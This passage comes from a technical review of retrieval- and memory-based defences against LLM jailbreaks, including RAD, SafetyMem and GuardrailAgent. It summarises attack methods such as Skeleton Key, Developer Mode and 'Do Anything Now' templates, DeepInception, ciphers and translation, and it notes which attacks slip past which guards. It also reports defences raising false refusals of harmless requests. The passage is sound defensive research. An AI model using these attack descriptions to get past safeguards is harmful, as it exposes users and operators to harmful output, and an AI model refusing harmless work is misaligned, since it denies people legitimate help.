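The search needed only 8 to 16 stored examples to recognise Skeleton Key almost every time, and the main test had 100, so finding the right entries wasn't the main obstacle. The attack still succeeded on Qwen 32.6% of the time, compared with 10.2% on Llama-3.1, presumably because Qwen received the right refusals and often answered anyway. The search was less accurate for translated requests, but none of them succeeded. They were easy to stop, since fixed refusals had already cut their success rate to 1.7%.

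More examples helped on average. Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM together succeeded 18.5% of the time with two examples, 17.6% with three and 16.2% with four. On Qwen, however, Skeleton Key succeeded 34.7% of the time with two examples, 43.9% with three and 32.6% with four, so three examples did no better than no defence. ReNeLLM's success rate on Qwen is 15% in the main results but 21% in the list for four examples, and this mismatch is unexplained.

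Some of the variation may come from the instruction that accompanies the refusals. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three fixed refusals to two kinds of safety instruction and tested them on AdvBench requests disguised with six jailbreaks. When the instruction described the model's role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant"), the refusals raised Qwen-7B-Chat's share of safe answers from 94.6% to 99.1%. When the instruction described a task, beginning "Your task is to provide", the same refusals lowered the share from 96.5% to 82.9%. The refusals hardly changed Llama-2-7B's results with the task instruction, and they made Qwen3-8B's results worse with both instructions.

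Chen and colleagues' wrapper also opens with "Your task is to provide". They compared two, three and four examples but not different wordings, and they didn't report the wrapper's effect without examples. The AdvBench figures may not carry over, because Wang, Yang and colleagues' refusals were unrelated to the attacks. Across their four test sets, the refusals lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 4.0 points with the task instruction and 0.9 points with the role instruction, but the effect varied widely between models. A developer would do better to test several wordings on the target model than to adopt the role instruction because of the AdvBench result.

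Searching the store takes much more time and memory than adding two fixed refusals. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, retrieving four examples raised the running time from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. The search accounted for 13.3 seconds of the increase and the longer prompts for the rest. The embedding model also needed 29 GB of graphics memory, about as much as the target model. Chen and colleagues call the overhead negligible in one place and manageable in another, and "manageable" is more accurate. With a much larger target model, the same embedding model would add relatively less overhead.

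### Taking the disguise apart

Wang, Liu and Xiao (2024), in *RePD*, observe that most jailbreaks consist of a harmful question and a template that hides it, such as a role-play story or an encoding. They instead use retrieval to help the model separate the two, so that it can judge the question without the template. Their store therefore holds templates with a gap where the question goes.

When a request arrives, the system embeds it and finds the closest template by cosine similarity. It fills the template's gap with a random harmful question to make a complete jailbreak whose parts are known. The prompt to the target model shows how to split this jailbreak into template and question, then instructs the model to split the user's request the same way. The model must state the question before answering, and must refuse if the answer would be harmful. For example, if a user wraps a question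 about hacking a bank in a "Developer Mode" template, which tells the model to ignore its rules, the model first writes out the question and then declines to answer it.

Extracting the question also helps with ciphers. A stored refusal may lead the model to reject harmless messages in the same cipher, but if the model can read the cipher, extracting the question lets it answer those messages and still refuse harmful ones.

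Wang, Liu and Xiao tested RePD on harmful prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of user conversations. With RePD, their attacks succeeded 26% of the time overall on Vicuna-7B and 13% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 92% and 69% with Self-Reminder. Using one model to extract the question and another to answer it lowered the rates to 6% and 1% but roughly doubled the time. This probably helps because the second model sees only the question, whereas a single model has to work out what the template says while also ignoring it.

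The retrieved template explains only part of the improvement. Without it, the model still has to find and state the question. In the paper's table, attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded 34% of the time without retrieval and 12% with it. The paper's text gives 54% and 31% for Vicuna, and neither 12% nor 31% matches the 26% with retrieval in the main results. All the comparisons favour retrieval, but the size of its benefit is uncertain. When the store lacked the attack's template, the success rate rose slightly but stayed below 15%. Wang, Liu and Xiao attribute this to the extraction instruction, which doesn't depend on what the store contains.

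They also tested attackers who know how the defence works. These attackers succeeded 76% of the time on Vicuna-7B when the wording of RePD's prompt was fixed. Randomly replacing words in that prompt with synonyms on each request cut this to 6%. The attack tools ran mostly on their default settings, so a tool designed to cope with changing wording might do better. Safety Context Retrieval may have the same weakness as the fixed prompt, because its wrapper never changes. Chen and colleagues don't say whether PAIR and TAP could adapt to the retrieved refusals while searching for a prompt.

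### Whether the defence is harmless

All three papers claim that their defences leave ordinary use largely intact. Wei and colleagues make the strongest claim, that in-context defence avoids the false refusals common with filters. As evidence, they report that Vicuna and GPT-4 scored about the same with the defence as without it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and MT-Bench, which rates answers to general requests.

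Chen and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming exercises (HumanEval). The average score on MMLU stayed at 63.3%, and the average on GSM8K fell from 70.3% to 69.1%. Llama-3.1's HumanEval score dropped from 61.6% to 57.3%, while Qwen's rose from 67.1% to 78.7%. They attribute the changes for Llama-3.1 to randomness, but they had set the models to choose the most probable token every time, so random sampling can't be the reason. The extra text evidently changes how the models write code.

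Almost none of these tasks resemble an attack, so they can't show whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests that do. Wang, Liu and Xiao did count refusals, using 200 harmless questions written by GPT-4. Their tables show refusal rates of 1% to 6% for the single-model version, although the introduction gives an average of 8.2%. But these questions were of the kind that is easiest to recognise as harmless, because they had asked GPT-4 for one-sentence questions with a clear and legal purpose, on subjects such as geography and history.

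XSTest's harmless questions are a better test because they contain words such as "kill" in innocent senses, but none of the three papers used them. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows that ordinary benchmarks can miss unnecessary refusals. Self-Reminder and another defence that adds text to the prompt had average refusal rates below 1% on science, mathematics and programming questions, but they raised refusals on XSTest by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points. The target was a diffusion language model, which refines many words at once instead of writing them in order, so the increases may differ for ordinary chatbots. Zhang and colleagues included in-context defence when they used XSTest to measure refusals by ordinary chatbots. They concluded that defences of this kind usually balance safety and usability better than simple filters or methods that make the model scrutinise each request, though results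 differed greatly between models.

That finding concerns fixed examples, and Safety Context Retrieval has a problem that fixed examples don't. It retrieves attacks even for harmless requests, so a question about killing a frozen program may bring up refused requests about killing people. The LaTeX entries are a greater worry, because a student's request for help with a half-empty table could retrieve several refused prompts that match it almost word for word. Nothing in the store shows the model that most such tables are harmless.

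A developer could easily test for this by sending harmless XSTest questions, along with genuine requests in the format of each stored attack, first with the store empty and then after each addition. Hu and Hooi later ran XSTest with an empty and a filled memory, but their memory holds rules about attack strategies. The published results don't include the false refusal rate on such requests for a store of attacks and refusals.

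## Storing known attacks for a separate filter to consult

If a guard reads the memory, the stored attacks stay out of the target model's prompt, and the target model answers every allowed request as it would without a defence.

The guard also makes an explicit decision, which a developer can log alongside the entries that led to it. If the guard computes a score first, the developer can set the threshold for blocking. Because most guards read only text, they can share one memory across models that a developer can reach only through an API.

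Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, put the same guard in front of ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, whose weights are not public. The guard compares each prompt with the three most similar stored jailbreaks and blocks close matches. It then checks the remaining prompts against summaries of known attack strategies. In tests with over 1,400 attack prompts, it caught between 90.9% and 93.1% before they reached the target model, depending on the model. It also flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. Chang and colleagues chose these older models because their own protection is weak, which makes the guard's contribution easy to see.

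The main drawback is delay, because the user normally has to wait for the guard before the target model starts to answer. GuardrailAgent takes an average of 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 seconds if it also checks the response. Running it on GPT-4.1-mini costs about $6,000 per million requests for the prompt check alone and $9,000 for both checks. The response check adds little protection. Among attacks that drew an unsafe answer from ChatGLM3, 13.7% got past the prompt check, and the response check caught only about one in six of those.

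### How Retrieval-Augmented Defense works

A guard can also use past attacks to identify the request hidden in a disguised prompt. Yang, Chen and colleagues built RAD, the guard in the earlier F1 example, to do this. They presented it in *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

Each record in RAD's database has fields for a plain harmful request, a jailbreak that disguises it, an analysis and guidance, according to the data release, *RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data*. A language model helped write the analysis and guidance. When a prompt arrives, RAD embeds it with Contriever, a public embedding model, and retrieves similar records, which it uses to infer the hidden request and the attack strategy.

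For the earlier request about a retired chemist in a novel, the search might return the film-script attack and the plain request behind it, which was for bomb-making instructions. RAD can then infer by analogy that the plain request behind the novel is for poison-making instructions and that the strategy is fiction. The plain request is much easier to judge than the story. RePD, the defence by Wang, Liu and Xiao, similarly separates the question from its disguise, but the target model does the separating. In RAD, the guard does it, so the target model never sees a prompt that the guard blocks.

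The database has 10,991 records built from 892 harmful requests, or about 12 versions of each request. PAIR attacks account for 1,995 of the records. The rest include fixed templates, "Do Anything Now" prompts that tell the model to play an AI without rules, and PAP attacks, which rewrite a request using persuasion techniques such as an appeal to authority.

To add a new strategy, a developer can apply it to some known harmful requests, have a model write the analysis and guidance, and append the records to the file. RAD's code builds the search index from that file, so it can retrieve the new records for the next request without any model being trained.

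The database has weaknesses that other stores of attacks are likely to share. It contains 94 exact duplicates, which can take up places among the retrieved records without adding evidence. No field shows where a record came from, so a developer who stops trusting one source can't easily remove its records. All the text is in English. The file is also a large collection of jailbreaks, and Yang and colleagues require people to accept conditions before downloading it.

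Yang and colleagues tested RAD on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, and added 313 harmless counterparts. Their core experiments used Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. They report that RAD made PAP and PAIR substantially less effective while rejecting few harmless requests, but their abstract gives no percentages. The data release has no scores either, and it still lacks the evaluation files needed to reproduce the published tables.

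None of the test requests overlap with the 892 in the database, but PAP and PAIR are both among its stored strategies. The result therefore applies to known strategies used on new requests and doesn't show how RAD handles an attack withheld from the database.

### Choosing a threshold

RAD lets the developer adjust the balance between safety and usefulness, and Yang and colleagues evaluated it at a range of settings instead of a single one. The general principle is easiest to see in a guard that gives each request a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1 and blocks it when:

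*s*(*x*) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. Suppose such a guard gives five attacks scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and five harmless requests scores of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. These scores are invented, and RAD may compute its own differently. Moving the threshold has the following effect.

| Threshold | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests refused | ASR | FRR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
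| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0% | 40% | 75% |

No threshold completely separates attacks from harmless requests, because one harmless request scores higher than two of the attacks. Lowering the threshold blocks more of both. To stop more attacks without refusing more harmless requests, the developer has to improve the scores, for example with better entries or a better model to read them.

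F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.50, but that may not be the best setting for a real service. With 100 attacks in every 100,000 requests, as before, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 stops 40 more attacks and refuses 19,980 more harmless requests. This makes sense only if letting one attack through is at least about 500 times as bad as refusing one harmless request. Lowering the threshold again to 0.25 stops only 20 more attacks for the same number of extra refusals, so letting an attack through would have to be about 1,000 times as bad. A real guard should refuse far fewer harmless requests than this one, but its developer would face a similar choice. Two products could share a memory but use different thresholds, with a stricter one for a public chatbot than for a tool that security researchers use.

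The right threshold can change as the memory grows. If a guard's score is the similarity between the request and the closest stored attack, then:

*s*(*x*) = max cos(*x*, *e*ᵢ), taken over all entries *e*ᵢ

Adding an entry can raise this maximum but never lower it, so with a fixed threshold, each attack added to the store either raises the false refusal rate or leaves it unchanged. A developer should recheck the threshold on harmless requests after each batch of additions. This recheck also matters when a language model reads the entries and gives the score, because an addition could then raise or lower the score.

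### RAD in a rival team's test

The PAIR result in the F1 example is one of six that Choi and colleagues reported for RAD. Each test used Qwen3-8B as the target model and 320 requests of each kind. Besides attacks described earlier, they used FlipAttack and AutoDAN-Turbo. FlipAttack reverses the order of letters or words and asks the model to decode them. AutoDAN-Turbo keeps a library of strategies that have worked and looks up promising ones for each new request.

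| Attack | ASR without a guard | ASR with RAD | FRR with RAD | F1 with RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 76.9% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 92.6% |
| TAP | 93.8% | 30.0% | 3.1% | 81.3% |
| FlipAttack | 81.3% | 31.3% | 2.8% | 80.5% |
| PAIR | 91.9% | 36.9% | 3.8% | 76.2% |
| PAP | 87.2% | 45.9% | 3.4% | 69.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 88.4% | 60.6% | 4.4% | 55.8% |

RAD reduced the success rate of every attack, but by very different amounts. The differences are too large to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval is 8.2% to 15.2% for ReNeLLM and 55.2% to 65.8% for AutoDAN-Turbo. A more likely explanation is that the prompts from some attacks resemble one another more than those from others. ReNeLLM places every request in one of three scenarios, such as filling in a table, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo mixes many techniques.

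Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern with GuardrailAgent. It caught every prompt from two fixed templates, but only 70.0% to 76.9% of PAIR prompts, depending on the target model. They attribute the difference to PAIR's constant rewriting, which makes its prompts more varied. They also replaced words in attack prompts with synonyms to make the prompts less similar to stored ones. More of them got past the similarity search, but the check against attack strategies caught enough of these that overall detection improved slightly.

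Choi and colleagues also report results for filters that rely on training alone. RAD let through fewer attacks of every kind than Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, although the difference was small for PAP and PAIR. The two refused harmless requests at similar rates. GuardReasoner, a filter trained to reason before it decides, let through 19.1% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks, far fewer than RAD, but 60.6% of ReNeLLM attacks, far more than RAD. It also refused about 7% of harmless requests, roughly twice as many as RAD. RAD might have stopped more attacks with its threshold lowered to match that refusal rate, but Choi and colleagues report results for only one setting.

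In these results, RAD roughly halved PAP's success rate and cut PAIR's by more, which is compatible with Yang and colleagues' description of a substantial reduction for both. But the tests differ in ways that could affect the numbers.

Choi and colleagues count every harmful prompt that a guard allows as a successful jailbreak, even if the target model would have refused it. This makes RAD look worse, though probably not by much. Without a guard, Qwen3-8B answered 88.4% of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. If it answered the same share of those that RAD allowed, the success rate would fall from 60.6% to 53.6%. The same correction would lower ReNeLLM's rate from 11.3% to 8.7%. The difference would be larger with a target model that refuses more attacks by itself.

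The contents of the memory may matter more. Choi and colleagues generally start an adaptive memory empty and fill it using 80 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. If they did this with RAD, its database was much smaller than the 10,991 records that Yang and colleagues released. If they used the released database, RAD had no records made specifically with FlipAttack or AutoDAN-Turbo, but that wouldn't explain the poor result for PAP, which the released database covers.

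Detection also depends on the model that reads the memory. Choi and colleagues ran their own guard on Qwen3-8B, and if they also ran RAD on it, RAD had a smaller model than in Yang and colleagues' core experiments. Chang and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered their guard's detection of attack prompts from 93.1% to 85.6%. The strength of the attacks may also differ. Choi and colleagues used a model with 235 billion parameters to write the attacks, and for each request they kept the prompt that worked best on the unguarded target. The attacker model did not adapt these prompts to RAD, so an attacker who could query RAD repeatedly might get past it more often.

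RAD's false refusal rate of 2.8% to 4.4% might be higher on harmless requests that look alarming, because most of Choi and colleagues' harmless counterparts look ordinary. Three of the paper's authors rated how harmful 100 of them appeared, and the average was 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5.

This protection adds delay. On Choi and colleagues' hardware, RAD took an average of 6.3 seconds per request and made 11 language-model calls, probably because it checks the relevance of the retrieved records before it decides. SelfDefend, a guard without a memory, made one call and took 0.9 seconds. But fewer calls don't always mean less delay. Choi and colleagues' own guard makes only two calls but took 12.9 seconds.

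### A memory of the model's internal states

RAD and GuardrailAgent compare texts, whereas Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) compare the activations that prompts produce inside a model in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*. They liken their system to the immune system, which recognises infections it has met before. The memory stores activations from past attacks and from harmless prompts, each with a simulated response.

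The system first has to choose which of the model's layers to use. It compares the activations of attacks and harmless prompts at each layer and picks the one where their average cosine similarity is lowest, since the two kinds of prompt are easiest to tell apart there. For a new prompt, it takes the activations *h* at the last token, finds the most similar stored attacks and harmless prompts, and averages each group. With *h*ₐ for the average attack and *h*ᵦ for the average harmless prompt, the rule is:

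jailbreak if cos(*h*ₐ, *h*) > cos(*h*ᵦ, *h*), harmless if the reverse

The rule labels a prompt "jailbreak" whether its similarities to the attacks and the harmless prompts are 0.96 and 0.48 or 0.81 and 0.80. It has no category for uncertain cases, but a developer could add one by setting a threshold for the difference between the two similarities.

The system uses two language models to check every request a second time. The first, the simulation agent, decides whether to answer or refuse and drafts a response. The second, the reflection agent, reads the request, the draft and the label from the memory. If it finds a mistake, it sends feedback and the simulation agent tries again, until the reflection agent accepts the result. The reflection agent is instructed to prefer refusal when it is uncertain. In an example from the paper, the simulation agent writes the propaganda an attacker requested,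 the reflection agent confirms that the request is a jailbreak, and the user sees only a refusal.

Leng and colleagues tested the system on five open models with 850 prompts per attack. DrAttack splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, Base64 is a way of encoding text, and the Zulu attack translates the request into that language. The shares of attacks detected were:

| Target model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DrAttack | Base64 | Zulu |
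|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 95% | 93% | 86% | 95% | 92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94% | 88% | 84% | 91% | 19% |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 91% | 65% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99% | 98% | 76% | 65% | 60% | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 96% | 78% | 96% | 100% | 32% |

The system detected nearly all GCG and AutoDAN prompts but missed most of the Zulu prompts on three of the five models. Leng and colleagues claim 98% accuracy in their abstract but an average of 85% in their introduction. The 85% is an average of accuracy and F1 scores, and the detection rates alone average 83%. These rates don't show how often the system refuses harmless prompts. Leng and colleagues tested for such false alarms on other datasets and describe them as rare.

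They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using Llama-2-7B as the target and GPT-4o-mini for the agents.

| Version | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DrAttack | Base64 | Zulu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 76% | 95% | 72% | 55% | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| Agents only | 93% | 96% | 57% | 75% | 88% | 16% | 71% |
| Memory and agents | 99% | 98% | 76% | 65% | 60% | 19% | 70% |

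On average, the agents did just as well without the memory, so these results don't support Leng and colleagues' conclusion that every part is indispensable. The memory helped considerably with PAIR and slightly with three other attacks, but it made detection worse for DrAttack and much worse for Base64. By itself, the memory missed every Base64 prompt, and its wrong labels probably led the agents to accept some prompts that they would otherwise have caught. A guard that passes the memory's verdict to a second model should therefore also pass a measure of confidence in that verdict.

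The delay is unclear. The paper's efficiency table implies about 3 seconds per request, but the text says the system adds around 10.

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, classifies guards that do this as intra-processing guardrails. Leng and colleagues' two agents run through an API, but the memory requires an open model that the developer can run directly. Activations from one model also can't be used with another, so the memory loses one of the main advantages of a separate guard. To protect a second model, the developer would have to run all the original prompts through it, and the memory doesn't store them as text.

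### Images

Some attackers hide a harmful request in a picture, for example as text, and ask a model that reads images to follow it. In *JailDAM*, Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a detector that doesn't need examples of these attacks, because its memory contains unsafe concepts instead. GPT-4o reads a policy on harmful content and lists concepts for each category, such as "unauthorized access" and "biometric leaks" for privacy violations. CLIP, a model that embeds both text and images, turns the concepts into embeddings.

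JailDAM scores how strongly the text and image of each request resemble every concept in the memory. A small neural network called an autoencoder, trained only on safe requests, compresses these scores and then reconstructs them. It should therefore reconstruct the scores of a safe request well and those of an attack badly, so JailDAM treats a request as a jailbreak when the reconstruction error is above a threshold. If a request resembles none of the stored concepts, JailDAM can also replace the least-used concept with a new one based on that request.

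Nian and colleagues report that JailDAM is faster and more accurate than earlier detectors on several benchmarks. The autoencoder needs training, but the target model does not, and JailDAM does not need access to that model's internals. Like RAD and GuardrailAgent, it can therefore protect a model that is available only through an API. Its threshold has a different meaning from theirs, though, because a high error shows that a request is unlike the safe ones used in training. An unusual but harmless picture could also produce a high error, so the developer would need to set the threshold using a wide range of safe images, including the kinds that users actually send.

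## Storing general rules drawn from past failures

A guard that compares requests with stored attacks works best when new attacks look like old ones. RAD, for example, did much worse against AutoDAN-Turbo's varied prompts than against ReNeLLM's three scenarios. Some systems therefore store a description of the attack strategy instead of the prompt. The description leaves out the topic, so it can serve as a rule for every request that uses the same strategy.

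Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is instructed not to reveal how novels end. A customer asks for a crossword whose answers, read in order, name the murderer in a particular detective novel, and the chatbot writes it. A memory of examples would store that prompt. If the next customer wants the same kind of crossword about a romance, the search may miss the stored prompt because much of its wording is about a different book. A memory of rules would store something like "If a request asks for a puzzle whose answers reveal an ending, treat it as a request for the ending", which applies to every book in the shop. If customers knew 20 such tricks and the shop sold 500 novels, 20 good rules could cover all 10,000 combinations of trick and novel.

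Writing a rule is harder than storing an example because the system has to work out which part of the prompt made the attack succeed, often from a single failure. The system also needs a language model to decide whether a new request fits the rule, since the two may share few words.

### Attack patterns combined with reasoning rules

*SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, ACL 2026) describes a system that stores both cases and rules. One part of its memory contains attack patterns, each with a name, an explanation and a list of past prompts that used it. The other part contains reasoning rules, each with a name, a rationale, objectives and actions. One rule is to infer the main intent behind a request and check whether a conversation is leading step by step towards an illegal answer.

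To build the patterns, Wang and colleagues collected 1,405 "Do Anything Now" templates and 5,000 prompts from JailbreakV, a public collection of jailbreaks. Filtering and removing duplicates left 858. The system compares each new jailbreak with every stored case. If it finds a similar one, a language model checks whether both use the same strategy. The system then adds the new jailbreak to the stored case's pattern or starts a new pattern.

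The system starts with a basic set of rules and revises them by judging prompts already labelled harmful or harmless, including 300 harmless ones. After a wrong verdict, a language model changes an existing rule or adds a new one, and the system tries the prompt again, up to three times. When the system correctly blocks an attack, a language model writes three harder variants of it. Any variant that gets through counts as a new failure to learn from.

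When a user sends a request, the system searches for the most relevant pattern, giving 70% of the weight to embedding similarity and 30% to shared keywords. A language model acting as an auditor then reads the request, the pattern and all the rules. It works out what the user wants, compares this with the rules, considers what could happen if the target model complied, and labels the request risky or safe.

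Wang and colleagues ran their main test on 483 attacks and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. They chose or edited the attacks by hand so that the harmful intent was implied or ambiguous. They used Llama Guard 3 to score the answers to the attacks and counted false refusals by searching for refusal phrases. The table compares SafetyMem against no defence and against the fixed refusals in Wei and colleagues' in-context defence.

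| Target model | ASR, no defence | ASR, fixed refusals | ASR, SafetyMem | FRR, no defence | FRR, fixed refusals | FRR, SafetyMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 88.2% | 45.1% | 15.8% | 21.1% | 30.7% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8% | 46.9% | 13.7% | 21.0% | 30.9% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8% | 41.4% | 10.1% | 19.9% | 30.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.4% | 49.5% | 18.2% | 20.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
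| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 42.4% | 11.8% | 18.1% | 27.1% | 11.6% |

SafetyMem stopped far more attacks than any of the six other defences tested. The next-best defence on each model let through 39% to 49% of attacks. SafetyMem took 2.6 to 3.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 seconds for the undefended models.

The attacks may have been less new to the system than they look. In *ShieldLearner*, Ni, Wang and Wang (2025) describe an earlier version of the same system, built from the same 858 jailbreaks and 300 harmless prompts. They refined its rules on 100 WildJailbreak attacks picked for their concealed intent, and SafetyMem's rules probably come from the same material. Wang and colleagues removed any test prompt they had used to build the memory, but the hard set comes from the same collection as those 100 attacks and was chosen on much the same basis. The 300 harmless prompts are from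 WildJailbreak too. The results are therefore good evidence of how the system handles new prompts of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar strategy.

The false refusal rates are also puzzling, because four of the five models refused fewer harmless prompts with SafetyMem than without it, and a filter placed in front of a model can only add refusals. One possible reason is that the auditor is instructed to continue with a normal response if it finds no risk, which may make the target model more willing to answer. Some of the rates also can't come from a single run, since 12.6% of 210 prompts is about 26.5. Small differences between these figures therefore deserve little weight.

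### What the cases and the rules each contribute

Wang and colleagues also ran the hard test with parts of the system removed. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the FRR.

| Version | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.8% / 12.6% | 13.7% / 12.0% | 10.1% / 10.3% | 11.8% / 11.6% |
| Without the harder variants | 18.3% / 17.6% | 16.8% / 18.5% | 13.1% / 14.1% | 13.8% / 17.6% |
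| Without attack patterns | 21.9% / 29.3% | 20.8% / 27.0% | 16.6% / 26.3% | 16.8% / 27.6% |
| Without reasoning rules | 28.5% / 24.2% | 26.7% / 22.9% | 22.2% / 22.0% | 22.4% / 20.5% |

Removing the rules let through the most attacks, while removing the patterns caused the most false refusals. With rules but no patterns, every model's refusal rate on harmless prompts was 6 to 10 percentage points higher than with no defence. General rules seem to make the auditor flag too many harmless requests, and past cases seem to correct this, perhaps because they help the auditor detect that a harmless request differs from the real attacks.

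But cases can also cause false alarms. To illustrate what the patterns add, Wang and colleagues give two prompts that the auditor labelled safe without a pattern and risky with one. In one, a vet describes ending a dog's pregnancy because it endangers her health. In the other, a character in a crime novel considers bribing the police but decides against it. Both requests are close to harmless. The auditor still does better on average with the patterns, but the examples show how a past role-play attack can make an ordinary story look dangerous.

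OR-Bench, a public set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, also measures this problem. SafetyMem's refusal rate ranged from 3.1% with GPT-4o to 34.6% with Qwen2.5-7B. SafetyMem refused less often than the six other defences on every model, but the published results leave out the undefended models, so they don't show whether it raised or lowered the refusal rate.

SafetyMem's memory is ordinary text, so a strong model can write it once and a smaller model can use it. Wang and colleagues report that memories written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 consistently made smaller models such as LLaMA3-8B harder to attack. They report only the attack success rate for these combinations, so a small model might still apply another model's rules less carefully to harmless requests.

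### If-then rules labelled by strategy

Hu and Hooi don't keep past prompts at all. Each entry in their memory has the form:

[*L*] If the request uses *P*, then *D*.

Here *L* is a short label for the attack strategy, *P* describes the disguise and *D* states what the model must refuse. The worked example uses DeepInception, an attack that asks for a story whose characters write their own stories, several layers deep, and propose the steps of a harmful plan. The first prompt is about exploiting software vulnerabilities, and it succeeds. The system then writes a rule against using nested role-play to obtain harmful instructions and labels it "roleplay-nested-persona". When a later prompt uses the same layered structure to ask about firearms, the system finds the rule and the model refuses.

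To find a rule, a language model reads the request and the list of stored labels. It returns one of those labels, "other" if the disguise is new, or "benign" if it detects no disguise. If it returns a stored label, the system retrieves the rules filed under it. If no rule has the right label, a language model looks for rules about similar methods, and if that fails, the system runs a keyword search. The system uses at most two rules, and none for a request marked "benign".

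Another language-model call reads the request and the rules, then chooses a hard refusal, a soft refusal or a normal answer. Hard refusals are for requests such as restoring a hidden malicious instruction or producing harmful code, and soft refusals are for cases that look less risky. Because the call can choose a normal answer, a triggered rule doesn't always block a harmless story. For a hard refusal, the target model receives strict orders to open with a set apology, stay under 80 words and ignore any user instruction not to refuse.

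The main test used AdvBench's 520 harmful requests with four kinds of disguise. Besides DeepInception, ReNeLLM and FlipAttack, Hu and Hooi used CodeChameleon, which encrypts a request and presents it as a coding task. The memory started empty for each attack, and successes that occurred before the system had written a rule counted against it. These are the success rates scored by GPT-4o-mini, first without a defence and then with the rule memory:

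| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 14.6% → 3.5% | 28.0% → 3.1% | 25.7% → 0.1% |
| CodeChameleon | 57.0% → 1.4% | 58.0% → 1.9% | 5.1% → 0.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 27.0% → 1.1% | 20.7% → 0.8% | 28.5% → 0.1% |
| FlipAttack | 30.4% → 0.4% | 45.0% → 0.2% | 10.3% → 0.1% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, about 7 of the 520 CodeChameleon prompts succeeded with the memory, compared with about 296 without it. AutoDefense, which has several models check each response before the user sees it, let through 3.3% to 18.3% across the same tests. The lowest figures in the table can't be exact, because 0.1% of 520 prompts is about half a prompt.

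The results support the claim that one rule can cover many topics, but they are weaker evidence that a rule can cover many versions of a disguise. The two prompts in the DeepInception example are identical except for the harmful task. Each test also used a long series of prompts made by a single attack method. A store of past prompts might do well under those conditions too. Hu and Hooi also tried an attack that combines disguises, but their main results come from repeated use of one attack at a time.

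The results also don't show that a memory is necessary. AegisLLM, a defence in which several models analyse each request, stores nothing between requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, it let through 1% of DeepInception attacks, 4% of CodeChameleon, 2% of ReNeLLM and 1% of FlipAttack, which is close to the rule memory's results. Hu and Hooi call it a strong peer on single requests but argue that it has to work out how to be safe again each time. That would be a disadvantage if AegisLLM needed more computation or failed on harder attacks, but these figures don't show either.

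### Why the system makes a decision from its rules

Hu and Hooi repeated the CodeChameleon test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with parts of their system removed, and each removal raised the attack success rate substantially. When the system put every stored rule into the prompt, the target model often failed to refuse. Hu and Hooi attribute this to the lack of a clear signal about which rules applied. When the system supplied only the relevant rules but presented them as reminders, without first deciding how to respond, the model often complied with the attack anyway. When the system stopped writing rules after failures, the same attack kept succeeding.

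The failure of reminders resembles Qwen's poor results against Skeleton Key in Chen and colleagues' tests. SafetyMem puts all its rules into one prompt and still performs well, probably because its auditor has to judge the request first.

The decision takes extra model calls and time. Hu and Hooi report 3.07 times as many calls as the undefended model and 1.43 times the delay. Once the memory has stabilized, each request needs one call to label it, one to choose a policy and one to answer. The delay probably grows less than the number of calls because the two extra calls each produce a single line of text. Their algorithm also has a language model judge every response, which would make four calls, but the reported figure seems to leave that one out, perhaps because the user already has the answer by then.

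Scores on ordinary tasks changed little. On MMLU and GSM8K, every model stayed within 2.3 points of its undefended score. But the share of XSTest's harmless questions that Qwen2.5-7B refused rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after the system had learned rules from all four attacks.

This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that refusals of harmless prompts do not increase as the memory grows. Hu and Hooi attribute the false refusals to the labelling step, which mistakes questions about killing a computer process or executing a plan for attacks. They argue that the problem is the classifier's precision, not the growth of the memory. But a wrong label leads to a refusal only if the memory holds a rule for it to trigger, so each new label gives the classifier another way to block a harmless question. A better classifier would help, but a developer should still expect false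 refusals to rise as the memory fills.

### Using failures as training data instead

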